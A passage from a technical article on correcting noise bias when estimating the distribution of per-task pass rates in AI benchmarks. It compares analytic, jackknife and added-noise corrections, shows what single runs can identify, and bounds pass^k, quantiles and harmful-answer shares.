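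With λ = 1 the noise variance doubles, as it does in half-samples, and the corrected F(1) in the normal example is again 0.836. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.838, because the bend in the curve causes less error over a shorter extrapolation. But dividing by a small λ² magnifies chance differences between the two estimates. The draft gives no rule for choosing λ, and its derivation assumes normal errors. As λ gets very small, the result approaches that of the analytic correction with a very small bandwidth, so λ has much the same role as h.

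| Method | Data needed for each task | Choice to make |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic correction | Score and noise variance | Bandwidth h |
| Split-sample jackknife | Results of at least two separate trials | How to split the trials |
| Added noise | Score and noise variance | Noise multiple λ |

Jochmans and Weidner recommend the split-sample jackknife whenever the separate trials are available. They make exceptions mainly for collections of published studies whose raw data are unavailable and for models that take a long time to re-estimate.

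### How much bias remains

The next table shows the corrections applied to the normal example with an unlimited number of tasks, so that only bias is left. The analytic figures assume a very small bandwidth. Added noise with λ = 1 gives the same figures as the jackknife.

| Noise variance | Quantity | True | Naive | Analytic | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | F(1) | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
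| 0.25 | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| 1 | F(1) | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| 1 | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 3.29 | 2.76 | 2.55 |

Both corrections remove most of the bias when noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, but they leave between a fifth and a half of the bias when noise makes up half the variance. The jackknife does better than the shifted level at the 99th percentile, but this is partly because of the normal shape, where every quantile moves in proportion to its distance from the median.

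With the limited number of tasks in real suites, a correction can do well even when the noise is large. In Jochmans and Weidner's simulations, the noise variance was always at least as large as the true variance. The table below adds false rejection rates at two more deciles, again with a target of 5%. The tests and the root mean squared errors both use the analytic correction. Root mean squared error combines bias and random error into a typical distance from the truth.

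| Tasks, trials | Noise variance | False rejections at the 20th percentile, naive → corrected | At the 30th percentile | Root mean squared error of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 3 | 1.67 | 55% → 9% | 37% → 10% | 0.097 → 0.082 |
| 100, 4 | 1.25 | 73% → 8% | 56% → 9% | 0.076 → 0.058 |
| 200, 5 | 1.00 | 90% → 8% | 76% → 10% | 0.062 → 0.042 |

The jackknife's average curves for F were almost identical to the analytic ones, and it was slightly better for quantiles.

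The rejection rates improve far more than the root mean squared errors, which fall by 16% with 50 tasks and 32% with 200. With 50 tasks, much of the error is task-sampling noise, which these corrections cannot remove. The corrections also leave some bias. With 200 tasks or fewer, this bias is small compared with the sampling error, so the corrected tests look better than they would on a large suite.

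The table extends the earlier coverage example to larger suites. In that example, the noise variance of a single trial is twice the variance of the true values. The table gives the approximate share of 95% intervals for F(1) that contain the true value. The jackknife uses one split into equal halves.

| Trials per task | Tasks | Naive | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 89% | 95% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 42% | 95% |
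| 8 | 500 | 66% | 94% |
| 8 | 5,000 | under 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 500 | 1% | 72% |
| 2 | 5,000 | under 1% | under 1% |

With 20 trials per task, the jackknife fully corrects the interval that had covered the true value only 42% of the time. With two trials per task, it helps considerably on 500 tasks but fails on 5,000, where the remaining bias of 0.039 is much larger than the standard error of about 0.009.

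On small suites, a correction can also make the estimate less accurate. In theory it loses no precision once m is large, but with eight trials per task the jackknife's standard error for F(1) is about 36% higher than the naive one. Below roughly 180 tasks, the naive estimate of F(1) is typically closer to the truth, despite its bias. An evaluator with 100 tasks and eight trials each might still prefer the jackknife for a valid confidence interval, even though its point estimate is typically less accurate.

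## What a single run can and cannot reveal

The corrections need either separate trials or a noise variance for each task, and an evaluator who has run a suite only once may have neither. What the evaluator can still learn from the scores depends on whether each task has one pass-or-fail result, many items, or one graded score.

### One pass-or-fail result per task

Running each task once cannot distinguish a large population of tasks where the model has a true rate of 0.6 on every task from one where it always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the other 40%. If an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from either population and runs each once, each drawn task has a 0.6 chance of producing a pass, independently of the others. Every possible number of passes therefore has the same probability under both populations. For example, exactly 60 passes will occur about 8% of the time in either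 case.

The general proof is short. The chance that a randomly drawn task passes is the average true rate in the population, μ. With n independent tasks, any particular sequence of results with s passes therefore has probability

μ^s × (1 − μ)^(n − s)

This expression depends on the distribution of true rates only through its mean, μ. Two distributions with the same mean give every possible dataset the same probability, so no method can distinguish them, and adding tasks only makes the estimate of μ more precise. The mean is identified (unlimited tasks would determine its value), but the spread and the quantiles are not.

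The exceptions are true means of exactly 0 or 1, where every task must have the same true rate. A perfect score on 100 tasks doesn't establish that the true mean is 1, because a true mean of 0.97 would produce a perfect score about 5% of the time.

In this argument, the tasks are a sample from a population. On a fixed list of 100 tasks, the two models would differ, but it takes a second run to see the difference. The all-or-nothing model would score 60 every time, while the total for the model with a rate of 0.6 on every task would vary by about 5 from run to run.

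Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove more generally that t pass-or-fail trials per task carry no information beyond the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t, where p is a task's pass rate. They measure error by the area between the estimated and true distribution functions, which is at most 1 for rates between 0 and 1. For any method, there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t), or 0.25 with one trial, however many tasks there are. An example from Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, shows where such a figure comes from. A population with every rate at 0.5 is 0.5 away from one with half the rates at 0 and half at 1. One run can't distinguish the two, and any single estimate must be at least 0.25 away from at least one of them.

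Recording something else about each task, such as its length, does not solve the problem by itself. In *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response*, Do, Do and Nguyen (2024) call it trivial that a mixture of pass-or-fail distributions is not identifiable. They then show that an extra variable can make it identifiable if the tasks fall into a limited number of hidden groups and a formula of known type links the variable to the pass rate in each group. At any given length, though, the results still show only an average pass rate, and anything more comes from the assumed formula.

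The missing information can matter for decisions. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, study a planner who uses warning signals to decide when to help people at risk. One signal per person identifies only the mean risk. If two populations produce the same data but have different best dates for helping, any rule treats them alike and so does badly in at least one, no matter how many people the planner observes. A firm choosing an agent to work unsupervised has the same problem. One run of Li and colleagues' workflows would have shown GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 almost level, without revealing that Astra was far more consistent.

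Wang found a similar pattern when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Trial noise made up most of the noise in the differences between models at a sampling temperature of 0.8, while at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions. One answer per question shows only the total noise, which was similar at both temperatures.

Labels based on one run are also unreliable. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, about 16% of the tasks labelled hard after one run were no longer labelled hard over five runs.

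### How the corrections fail

The jackknife cannot be computed from a single run, because one trial cannot be split in half. The analytic correction can fail without warning. Its noise variance for a pass-or-fail task should be p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1), which is 0/0 when m is 1. Software that divides by m instead always returns zero, because p̂ from one trial is either 0 or 1. The estimated bias B(x) is then zero at every cut-off, so the "corrected" distribution is identical to the naive one.

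The other corrections have the same problem. Cochran's method subtracts nothing from the variance. The added-noise method divides by a standard error of zero, and if the software treats the result as infinite, this method also returns the naive distribution.

With 60 passes in 100 tasks, the naive estimate of F(x) is 0.4 from x = 0 to just below 1. This estimate is right on average if the model always passes some tasks and never passes the rest, but if every task's true pass rate is 0.6, the true F(0.5) is 0 and the true F(0.6) is 1.

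An evaluator could avoid the zeros by using the suite's overall pass rate for every task. Each task then gets a noise variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the variance of the scores, so the corrected variance is about zero and all the tasks appear equally hard. Another common method is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each task. This turns every p̂ into 1/3 or 2/3 and every noise variance into 0.22, leaving a corrected variance of about 0.02. The same 60 passes can give a variance of 0.24, 0.02 or 0, depending only on the convention.

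### What the mean does bound

The mean still rules out some distributions. Let S be the share of tasks with a true rate of at least t. Those tasks alone contribute at least S × t to the mean, so S can't exceed μ/t. They also contribute at most 1 each, while the remaining tasks contribute less than t each, so μ is at most S + (1 − S)t. Rearranging gives the lower limit:

max(0, (μ − t)/(1 − t)) ≤ S ≤ min(1, μ/t)

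The mean alone gives no tighter bounds. When μ is below t, S reaches its upper limit if a share μ/t of the tasks has a rate of exactly t and the rest have a rate of 0, and S is 0 if every task has a rate of μ. When μ is above t, S is 1 if every task has a rate of μ, and S approaches its lower limit if some tasks have a rate of 1 and the rates of the others approach t from below.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts on average, and an evaluator wants to know what share of prompts have a harm rate of at least 10%. That share could be anywhere from 0, if every prompt has a harm rate of 1%, to 10%, if a tenth of the prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the rest have a harm rate of 0. The mean barely constrains the 99th percentile, which could be anything from 0 to just under 100%.

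| Mean true rate | Cut-off t | Share of tasks at or above t |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0 to 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 0 to 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% to 100% |
| 60% | 90% | 0 to 67% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% to 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% to 100% |

The bounds are most useful when the mean is close to 0 or 1, but they assume that the evaluator knows the mean exactly. If 1,000 prompts produce ten harmful answers, the 95% interval for the mean is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Using the upper end of that interval gives a cautious upper limit of 18% on the share of prompts with at least a 10% chance of a harmful answer.

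Similar reasoning bounds pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is lowest when all tasks have the same true success rate and highest when every rate is 0 or 1, so it lies between μ^k and μ. With a mean of 0.6, pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.6. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, lies between μ and 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so with the same mean, pass@8 could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.999.

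Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, compute bounds of this kind by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. They study experiments that send fictitious job applications to employers. A job's callback rate corresponds to a task's true rate. With one application per job, they could estimate only the average callback rate, and estimating the variance takes at least two. Each further application per job adds a constraint to the program and can narrow the bounds.

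### One run with many items in each task

A single run is more informative when each task is a sub-benchmark or a type of job with many items. Suppose a model passes 28 of the 40 items in one sub-benchmark. The items act as trials, so m is 40 and the noise variance is 0.7 × 0.3/39 = 0.0054, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points. The evaluator can also split the items into two sets of 20 for the jackknife. A single run therefore provides the inputs for all three corrections, although each works well only if m is large enough for the number of tasks.

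The corrections then estimate how performance on populations of similar items varies between tasks. Someone interested only in the 40 items tested would remove too much noise, because the item-based variance includes the spread of the items' true rates as well as trial noise. If ten items have true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the item-based noise variance is 0.25/10 = 0.025, but rerunning the same items would produce a noise variance of only 0.017. One run cannot separate the two parts, for the same reason that one pass-or-fail result per task cannot reveal the spread of true rates.

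Items must also be independent draws. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error of the average score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A correction that ignored the grouping would remove only about a ninth of the noise variance on DROP, and less than a third on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions translated into ten languages. For the jackknife, the evaluator should keep all the questions on one passage in the same half.

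The corrections also leave shared noise in place, because an error common to the whole run affects both halves of the items alike.

### One graded score per task

Some continuous scores have no trial noise. When a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first word, Miller recommends using the probability it gives the correct option as the score. That probability is the task's true rate, so one run is enough and the naive distribution needs no correction. This doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning.

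Most graded scores, such as a judge's mark or the share of a job completed, are noisy. If the marks from one run have a variance of 0.10, differences in the true values could account for all of it or none of it. The analytic and added-noise corrections can still work, but the evaluator has to get the noise variance from elsewhere.

The safest source for the noise variance is a pilot that repeats some of the same tasks with the same model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports suitable figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. Over five runs, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. The scores from a single run should therefore have a variance of about 0.183, and subtracting 0.040 recovers the between-task variance of 0.143.

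Correcting F(x) requires more than the average noise variance, because the bias depends on the noise among tasks near x. In the Sonnet data, most of the noise came from a minority of tasks, so the average describes few tasks well. The amount of noise also differed between two sets of runs with the same model and settings. In the first set, 25% of the 87 tasks moved between score bands (fail, partial credit or pass), compared with 46% in the second set, which covered 50 of those tasks.

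Small pilots tend to understate the noise. *Does Timing Matter?*, a paper on measurement error in biology, warns that estimates of noise variance are highly skewed in small samples. If the noise is normal and the pilot runs one task twice, the estimated variance will be too low 68% of the time. Averaging the estimates over many tasks largely corrects this.

Even a large pilot can give misleading results for individual tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, ran 40 tasks 30 times each with one model before settling on five repeats for the main experiment. The task averages in the pilot and the main experiment had a correlation of 0.918, but 6 of the 40 differed by more than 0.3. On a pass-or-fail task, a drop of 0.3 in the true pass rate, from 0.9 to 0.6, raises the noise variance of a single run from 0.09 to 0.24.

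Borrowing the noise variance from another study requires a further assumption, which medical researchers call transportability. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that the outside data must have the same error model as the study's own. For AI evaluations, this means both studies must use the same grader, tools and sampling settings, and their models must be equally consistent on the same tasks.

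Even closely matched comparisons fail the last requirement. On the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the share of tasks that moved between score bands over five runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested Luna and the stronger model, Sol, three times each on finding the causes of system failures. Depending on the method, Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some passes but not all, and Sol 7–8%. If p is a model's chance of solving a given case, the noise variance of a single pass is the mean of p(1 − p). With three passes, the share of cases with mixed results is on average three times that mean, so the noise variance is about 0.11 for Luna and 0.025 for Sol. Using Luna's noise to correct Sol's scores would subtract four to five times too much.

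One can also assume a shape for the whole distribution. Wang found that true rates on many benchmarks roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score. This distribution is U-shaped, with many tasks near 0 or 1, and it implies that noise accounts for exactly half the variance of single-run scores. If this held for every model, one could calculate every quantile from the average alone. In Li and colleagues' data, it is fairly close for Kimi-K3 but not for GPT-6 Astra.

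| Model | Passed all 20 trials: predicted | Observed | Passed none: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 18% | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 46% | 8% | 29% |

Wang fitted the curve to pooled answers from models of similar accuracy, which averages away some of the differences between them. Wang also notes exceptions, including multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance.

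When no outside estimate of the noise is convincing, an evaluator can report results for a range of noise levels. *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* does this with a reliability ratio R, the share of the measured variance that is real. If marks have a variance of 0.10, the standard deviation of the true values is 0.30 when R is 0.9 and 0.22 when R is 0.5. If a conclusion holds for all plausible values of R, the missing noise estimate doesn't matter much.

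### Pooling similar tasks as if they were repeats

Another proposal is to group similar tasks and treat them as repeats, so that five refund tasks with one result each become one task with five trials. The corrections will then run, but they estimate the distribution of group averages instead of the distribution of the tasks' true rates. They treat differences between tasks in the same group as noise and remove them.

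In the ten-task suite, the true rates have a variance of 0.060. If the evaluator pairs tasks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, the pair averages have a variance of 0.058. If the evaluator instead pairs 1 with 10, 2 with 9, and so on, every pair averages 0.5, so the variance of the averages is zero. The evaluator can't tell from one run which pairing preserves most of the variance, because that depends on the unknown true rates.

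Even rewording a task can change what an evaluation measures. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency on identical inputs and robustness to reworded instructions as separate properties, and an agent can have one without the other. Biologists similarly distinguish technical replicates, which measure the same sample again, from biological replicates, which come from different animals or patients.

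Pooling is reasonable when the evaluator wants to know about types of task, as when each task has many items. It can also give a lower limit on the spread of individual true rates, because group averages never vary more than the tasks do. If the corrected variance between groups is 0.05 and the overall mean is 0.6, the variance of the true rates lies between about 0.05 and 0.24, apart from sampling error. The evaluator must choose the groups before seeing the results, because putting the passes in one group and the failures in another would produce the largest possible spread from any set of scores.

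## Where pass-or-fail scores break the formula's conditions

An evaluator who runs every task several times has separate trials to split and can estimate each task's noise variance, so all three corrections will run. Jochmans and Weidner proved their results under conditions that suit averages of continuous measurements, such as prices or exam marks. Pass-or-fail scores break four of these conditions:

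- The errors must vary continuously, but five pass-or-fail trials allow only six different scores.
- The standardized error ε (the error divided by its standard deviation) must have the same distribution at every true rate. On a task with a true rate of 0.1, ε is −0.75 in 59% of cases, when all five trials fail. On a task with a true rate of 0.5, it never takes that value.
- The noise variance must stay above some positive minimum, but p(1 − p) falls to zero at true rates of 0 and 1.
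- The true rates must have a smooth density, but a model may always solve many tasks and never solve many others.

### Scores on a grid

Pass-or-fail errors depend on the true rate because a score from m trials is always a multiple of 1/m. With five trials, for example, a task with a true rate of 0.43 can be off by −0.03 or +0.17 but not by 0.1, while a task with a true rate of 0.44 can be off by −0.04 or +0.16. Discrete errors would do little harm if they were unrelated to the true rate. If a coin toss decided whether each score was 0.1 above or 0.1 below the true rate, the scores would be spread as smoothly as the true rates, and the bias formula would still hold. More trials bring the pass-or-fail errors closer to a normal distribution, but the scores are still multiples of 1/m.

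The effect of the grid is visible when true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every possible score is then equally likely, with probability 1/(m + 1), as Ye and Bickel (2021) point out in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*. With five trials, a sixth of the tasks score 0, a sixth score 0.2, and so on. The true F(x) is x, and the bias formula gives (1 − 2x)/(2m).

The next table compares the formula with the actual bias for an unlimited number of tasks. The last column shows the result of applying the analytic correction with a bandwidth of 0.2 and noise variances estimated from the scores.

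| Cut-off x | True F(x) | Naive F(x) | Actual bias | Formula | Corrected F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.167 | +0.067 | +0.080 | 0.122 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.333 | +0.133 | +0.060 | 0.288 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.333 | +0.033 | +0.040 | 0.298 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.500 | +0.100 | +0.020 | 0.481 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.59 | 0.590 | 0.500 | −0.090 | −0.018 | 0.517 |

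At 0.3, midway between two possible scores, the formula is nearly right and the correction works very well. At 0.4, which is itself a possible score, the actual bias is five times what the formula gives. The naive F(x) jumps by a sixth at 0.4 and then stays flat until 0.6, while the true F(x) rises steadily, so the naive estimate is too high at the start of each step and too low at the end.

For a smooth density f, this adds a second term to the bias. If x lies a fraction r of the way from one possible score to the next, the bias is approximately

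[b_F(x) + f(x)(½ − r)] / m

The second term is zero midway between scores, where r is ½. In the evenly spread case, the actual bias at these midpoints is exactly m/(m + 1) times the formula's value, or five-sixths of it with five trials.

Both terms shrink at the rate 1/m, so subtracting only the first leaves an error of the same order at most cut-offs. A confidence interval at a fixed cut-off that coincides with a possible score still requires n/m² to go to zero, as the naive estimate does. For pass-or-fail scores, the corrections' weaker conditions apply only where the evaluator has accounted for the grid of possible scores.

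### The jackknife on a coarser grid

The split-sample jackknife has a worse problem, because scores from half the trials can take fewer values. With four trials, the possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but each half allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. The jackknife treats the whole difference between the naive full-sample and half-sample distributions as a sign of bias, although part of it arises only because the distributions have steps at different scores.

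With evenly spread true rates and unlimited tasks, the naive F(x) from four trials is off by 0.075 on average over all cut-offs. The jackknife raises this to 0.086. More trials reduce both errors, but the jackknife's error remains larger. With 20 trials, the average error is 0.016 for the naive estimate and 0.023 for the jackknife.

Choosing the cut-off carefully does not solve this problem when the halves are equal, because a point midway between two adjacent full-sample scores is never midway between two adjacent half-sample scores. With four trials, for example, the full-sample midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the half-sample midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75.

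### Working around the grid

For the analytic correction, the easiest remedy is to use a cut-off midway between two adjacent possible scores. If the cut-off is fixed, the evaluator can choose a number of trials that places it midway. A cut-off of 0.9 is midway if there are 5, 15 or 25 trials, but is itself a possible score if there are 10 or 20. A cut-off of 0.95 works with 10, 30 or 50 trials, and a cut-off of 0.5 works with any odd number.

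If the cut-off has to be a possible score, the evaluator can count half of the tasks that score exactly at the cut-off. In the evenly spread example, a third of the tasks score below 0.4 and a sixth score exactly 0.4. Counting half of that sixth gives an F(0.4) of 0.417, so the bias is now 0.017, close to the formula's 0.020.

Spreading out the scores works at every cut-off. The evaluator spreads each task's score evenly over an interval of width 1/m centred on it, so a score of 0.4 from five trials is spread from 0.3 to 0.5. This joins the midpoints of the flat steps in the naive F(x) with straight lines. It adds a variance of only 1/(12m²) to each score, so it doesn't change the leading bias. For the jackknife, the evaluator also spreads the half-sample scores, over intervals twice as wide.

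| Average error in F(x), evenly spread rates | 4 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.075 | 0.016 |
| Jackknife | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| Naive, scores spread out | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Jackknife, scores spread out | 0.017 | 0.001 |

After spreading, the jackknife removes two-thirds of the remaining error with four trials and about nine-tenths with 20. Evenly spread rates make this method look better than it otherwise would, because the true F(x) is itself a straight line. Spreading also makes little sense for scores of 0 and 1, since half of each interval falls outside the range of possible rates. On a suite with many such scores, it is better to leave those tasks at 0 or 1 and report their share separately.

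The kernel smoothing that Okui and Yanagi studied also removes the steps, but its standard bandwidth shrinks as the number of tasks grows. On a large suite with few trials per task, the bandwidth can become narrower than the gap between adjacent possible scores, and the steps reappear.

### The evidence from simulated pass rates

The best evidence for using the corrections on pass-or-fail data comes from a simulation that Jochmans and Weidner included in their 2019 draft but left out of the published article. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated either 50 tasks with five trials each or 100 tasks with ten trials each. They reported that the corrected deciles were nearly unbiased in both cases, even though the scores lay on a grid and the noise variance depended on the true rate.

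The formula does predict the average naive decile well in suites of this size. With 50 tasks and five trials, the 90th percentile of the measured scores is usually 1.0 and sometimes 0.8, and it averages 0.97. The formula predicts 0.98, and the true value is 0.9. Chance variation in the number of tasks at each score blurs the steps when one averages over many simulated suites. (The draft describes all the naive deciles as biased downwards, but this can't be right for the upper ones.)

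The analytic correction for quantiles always returns one of the measured scores. With five pass-or-fail trials, those scores are multiples of 0.2, so if the true 90th percentile is 0.9, every estimate is off by at least 0.1. Even if these errors cancel on average across suites, an evaluator has only one suite and so still gets an estimate that is off by at least that much.

A larger suite doesn't help either, because it removes the chance variation that blurred the steps. With unlimited tasks and five trials, the naive 90th percentile is always 1.0. Whatever the bandwidth, the correction never lowers the quantile level from 0.90 to below 0.86. Every level above 0.833 corresponds to a score of 1.0, so the corrected percentile is still 1.0.

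The ten-trial case is an easy test for a different reason. All nine deciles of the evenly spread rates are possible scores, so with unlimited tasks the naive deciles would be exactly right.

### True rates that pile up

Evenly spread rates have a smooth density everywhere except at 0 and 1. Ye and Bickel show that when the density is smooth, the largest error in the naive F(x) for x away from 0 and 1 shrinks like 1/m, but it can shrink as slowly as 1/√m when the density is bounded but has a jump.

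Their example has nine-tenths of the true rates spread evenly below 0.5 and one-tenth spread evenly above it, so the true F(0.5) is 0.9. A benchmark filtered to remove most of the tasks that models usually solve might look like this. With 21 trials per task, 0.5 lies midway between possible scores, so the grid adds no error there, but the naive F(0.5) is 0.833. Far more tasks have true rates just below 0.5 than just above it, so noise moves far more scores up across 0.5 than down. The formula gives a bias of zero, because the density is flat on both sides of the jump. Halving the naive estimate's error takes about four times as many trials.

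When many tasks share exactly the same true rate, running more trials narrows the range of cut-offs affected but may not reduce the largest error. Suppose a fifth of a suite consists of four-option questions on which the model can only guess, so each has a true rate of 0.25. None of these tasks should count at a cut-off just below 0.25. But with 20 trials, 41% of them score below 0.25, which raises the naive F(x) at that cut-off by 0.083. With 100 trials, the increase is 0.092.

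Success rates that pile up at 0 and 1 are more common, and they can be harmless. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The true rates have no density and the scores have no noise variance, so the conditions fail completely, but every measured score equals its true rate.

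Some real suites come close to this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. They used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more consistent.

Other suites have many more mixed results. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking workflows, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. The Gemini model failed every attempt on 6 tasks and had mixed results on the other 19. The Opus model failed every attempt on 8 tasks, passed every attempt on 6 and had mixed results on 11. The share of tasks with all passes or all failures was 24% for Gemini and 56% for Opus, while evenly spread true pass rates would give 22%. An evaluator therefore can't check the shape of the distribution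 for one model and assume it holds for the next.

### When true rates follow a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution covers all these cases with two parameters, a and b. Its density at rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is μ = a/(a + b). When a and b are both below 1, the density is U-shaped; when both equal 1, the rates are evenly spread; and when both are large, the rates cluster around the mean.

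For a pass-or-fail task the noise variance of a single trial is x(1 − x), so the bias formula needs the derivative of ½x(1 − x)f(x). Multiplying the Beta density by x(1 − x) raises both powers by one, and differentiating gives

b_F(x) = ½ f(x) [a − (a + b)x] = ½ (a + b)(μ − x) f(x)

To get the bias of a quantile q, one divides by f(q) and by m and reverses the sign. The density cancels, leaving

bias of the naive quantile ≈ (a + b)(q − μ) / (2m)

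Noise therefore moves every quantile away from the mean by the same proportion, (a + b)/(2m). This proportion depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of single-trial variance that is real rather than noise, which is 1/(1 + a + b) for a Beta distribution.

Zhou and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to each model's results. The fitted a + b ranged from 0.04 to 0.69, and the intraclass correlations from 0.95 down to 0.59. The table compares the fitted distributions for two of these models with other distributions, including the Beta(p, 1 − p) curve that Wang found on many benchmarks.

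| True rates | a + b | Intraclass correlation | Stretch with 5 trials | Stretch with 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, programming problems | 0.28 | 0.78 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming problems | 0.69 | 0.59 | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Wang's curve | 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Evenly spread | 2 | 0.33 | 20% | 5% |
| Harm rates near 1%, Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000% | 250% |

The formula is reliable only when m is much larger than a + b. The standard deviation of the scores provides a check, because noise multiplies it by exactly √(1 + (a + b)/m). For evenly spread rates and five trials, the standard deviation increases by 18%, close to the formula's 20%. For the harm rates and 20 trials, it increases by 145%, while the formula gives 250%.

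The harm rates in the last row average 1%, and their true 95th percentile is 3.0%. With 20 trials per prompt and unlimited prompts, the naive 95th percentile is 5%. The formula estimates the bias at 5 percentage points, so subtracting it would leave about zero. With 1,000 trials, subtracting the formula's bias of 0.1 points from the naive 3.1% gives the correct 3.0%. A few dozen trials may be plenty for typical programming problems but are far too few when harm rates are this low and similar.

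Jochmans and Weidner also require the density to have three bounded derivatives. A Beta density meets this smoothness condition, including at 0 and 1, only if a and b are both greater than 4, which puts the intraclass correlation below 1/9. Noise is then large relative to the real differences, so the evaluator needs many more than eight trials to make the correction small. When a + b is small, few trials are enough, but the density rises steeply at 0, at 1 or at both.

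### Cut-offs close to 0 or 1

A small correction can be misleading near those ends. The GPT-4.1 fit has a = 0.17 and b = 0.11. The next table shows the naive F(x) that would result from five trials and unlimited problems if the true rates followed this fit. The jackknife splits the five trials into groups of two and three.

| Cut-off | True F(x) | Naive F(x) | Actual bias | Formula | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
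| 0.50 | 0.390 | 0.391 | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0.369 |
| 0.90 | 0.512 | 0.503 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.544 |
| 0.99 | 0.624 | 0.503 | −0.122 | −0.045 | 0.544 |

In the middle of the range, the naive estimate needs almost no correction, and the jackknife makes it worse because of the grid. At 0.99, the naive estimate is far too high. It puts the share of problems that the model solves at least 99% of the time at half, but the true share is 38%. The error arises because the model solves many problems with true rates of 0.9 or 0.95 five times in a row by luck.

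None of the corrections deals with this properly. Even with the exact density, the formula accounts for little more than a third of the error. The analytic correction does much worse, because it has to estimate the noise from the scores. A problem with five passes has an estimated noise variance of zero, so the correction treats its score as exact. With a bandwidth of 0.2, it moves F(0.99) only from 0.503 to 0.515.

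The expansion behind the formula assumes that the noise is small compared with the distance from the true rate to the end of the range. At a true rate of 0.99 that distance is 0.01, while the noise from five trials has a standard deviation of 0.044. The standard deviation falls to 0.01 only at 99 trials, where the task would fail about once on average. Even five expected failures would require about 500 trials.

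The same thing happens near 0. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) models success rates with a Beta distribution and shows that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls like k^(−a) when k is large. With the GPT-4.1 fit, the model fails all five attempts on 29% of problems, but would fail 100 in a row on only 17%. A problem that the model can never solve always scores 0, but a problem with a score of 0 may still be solvable. The naive share of impossible problems is therefore too high on average, and the same is true of the naive share of problems that the model always solves.

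These figures also depend on the fitted curve being accurate where there is the least data. Zhou and colleagues found that their fits matched the share of problems passed on all five runs to within 1 percentage point on average, but they warn that the fit is sensitive when a and b are this small. Whichever method is used, five runs per problem provide little information about how the most reliable problems divide between true rates of 0.95 and 0.999.

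## What a few trials per task identify

The number of trials per task limits how much of the distribution of true rates any method can recover, however many tasks the suite has. One pass-or-fail trial per task identifies only the mean, and each further trial identifies one more moment.

### Trials and moments

The kth moment of the true rates is the average of p^k over tasks. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance.

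If the trials are independent, the useful information in m trials per task is the share of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m successes. A task with true rate p has j successes with probability

C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of m. Multiplied out, this is a sum of powers of p, none higher than p^m. Its average over tasks therefore depends only on the first m moments, so no method can distinguish two distributions that share them.

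The kth moment is the metric evaluators call pass^k, and pass@k depends only on the first k moments. Five trials per task therefore identify both metrics up to k = 5, but identifying pass^8 or pass@8 requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

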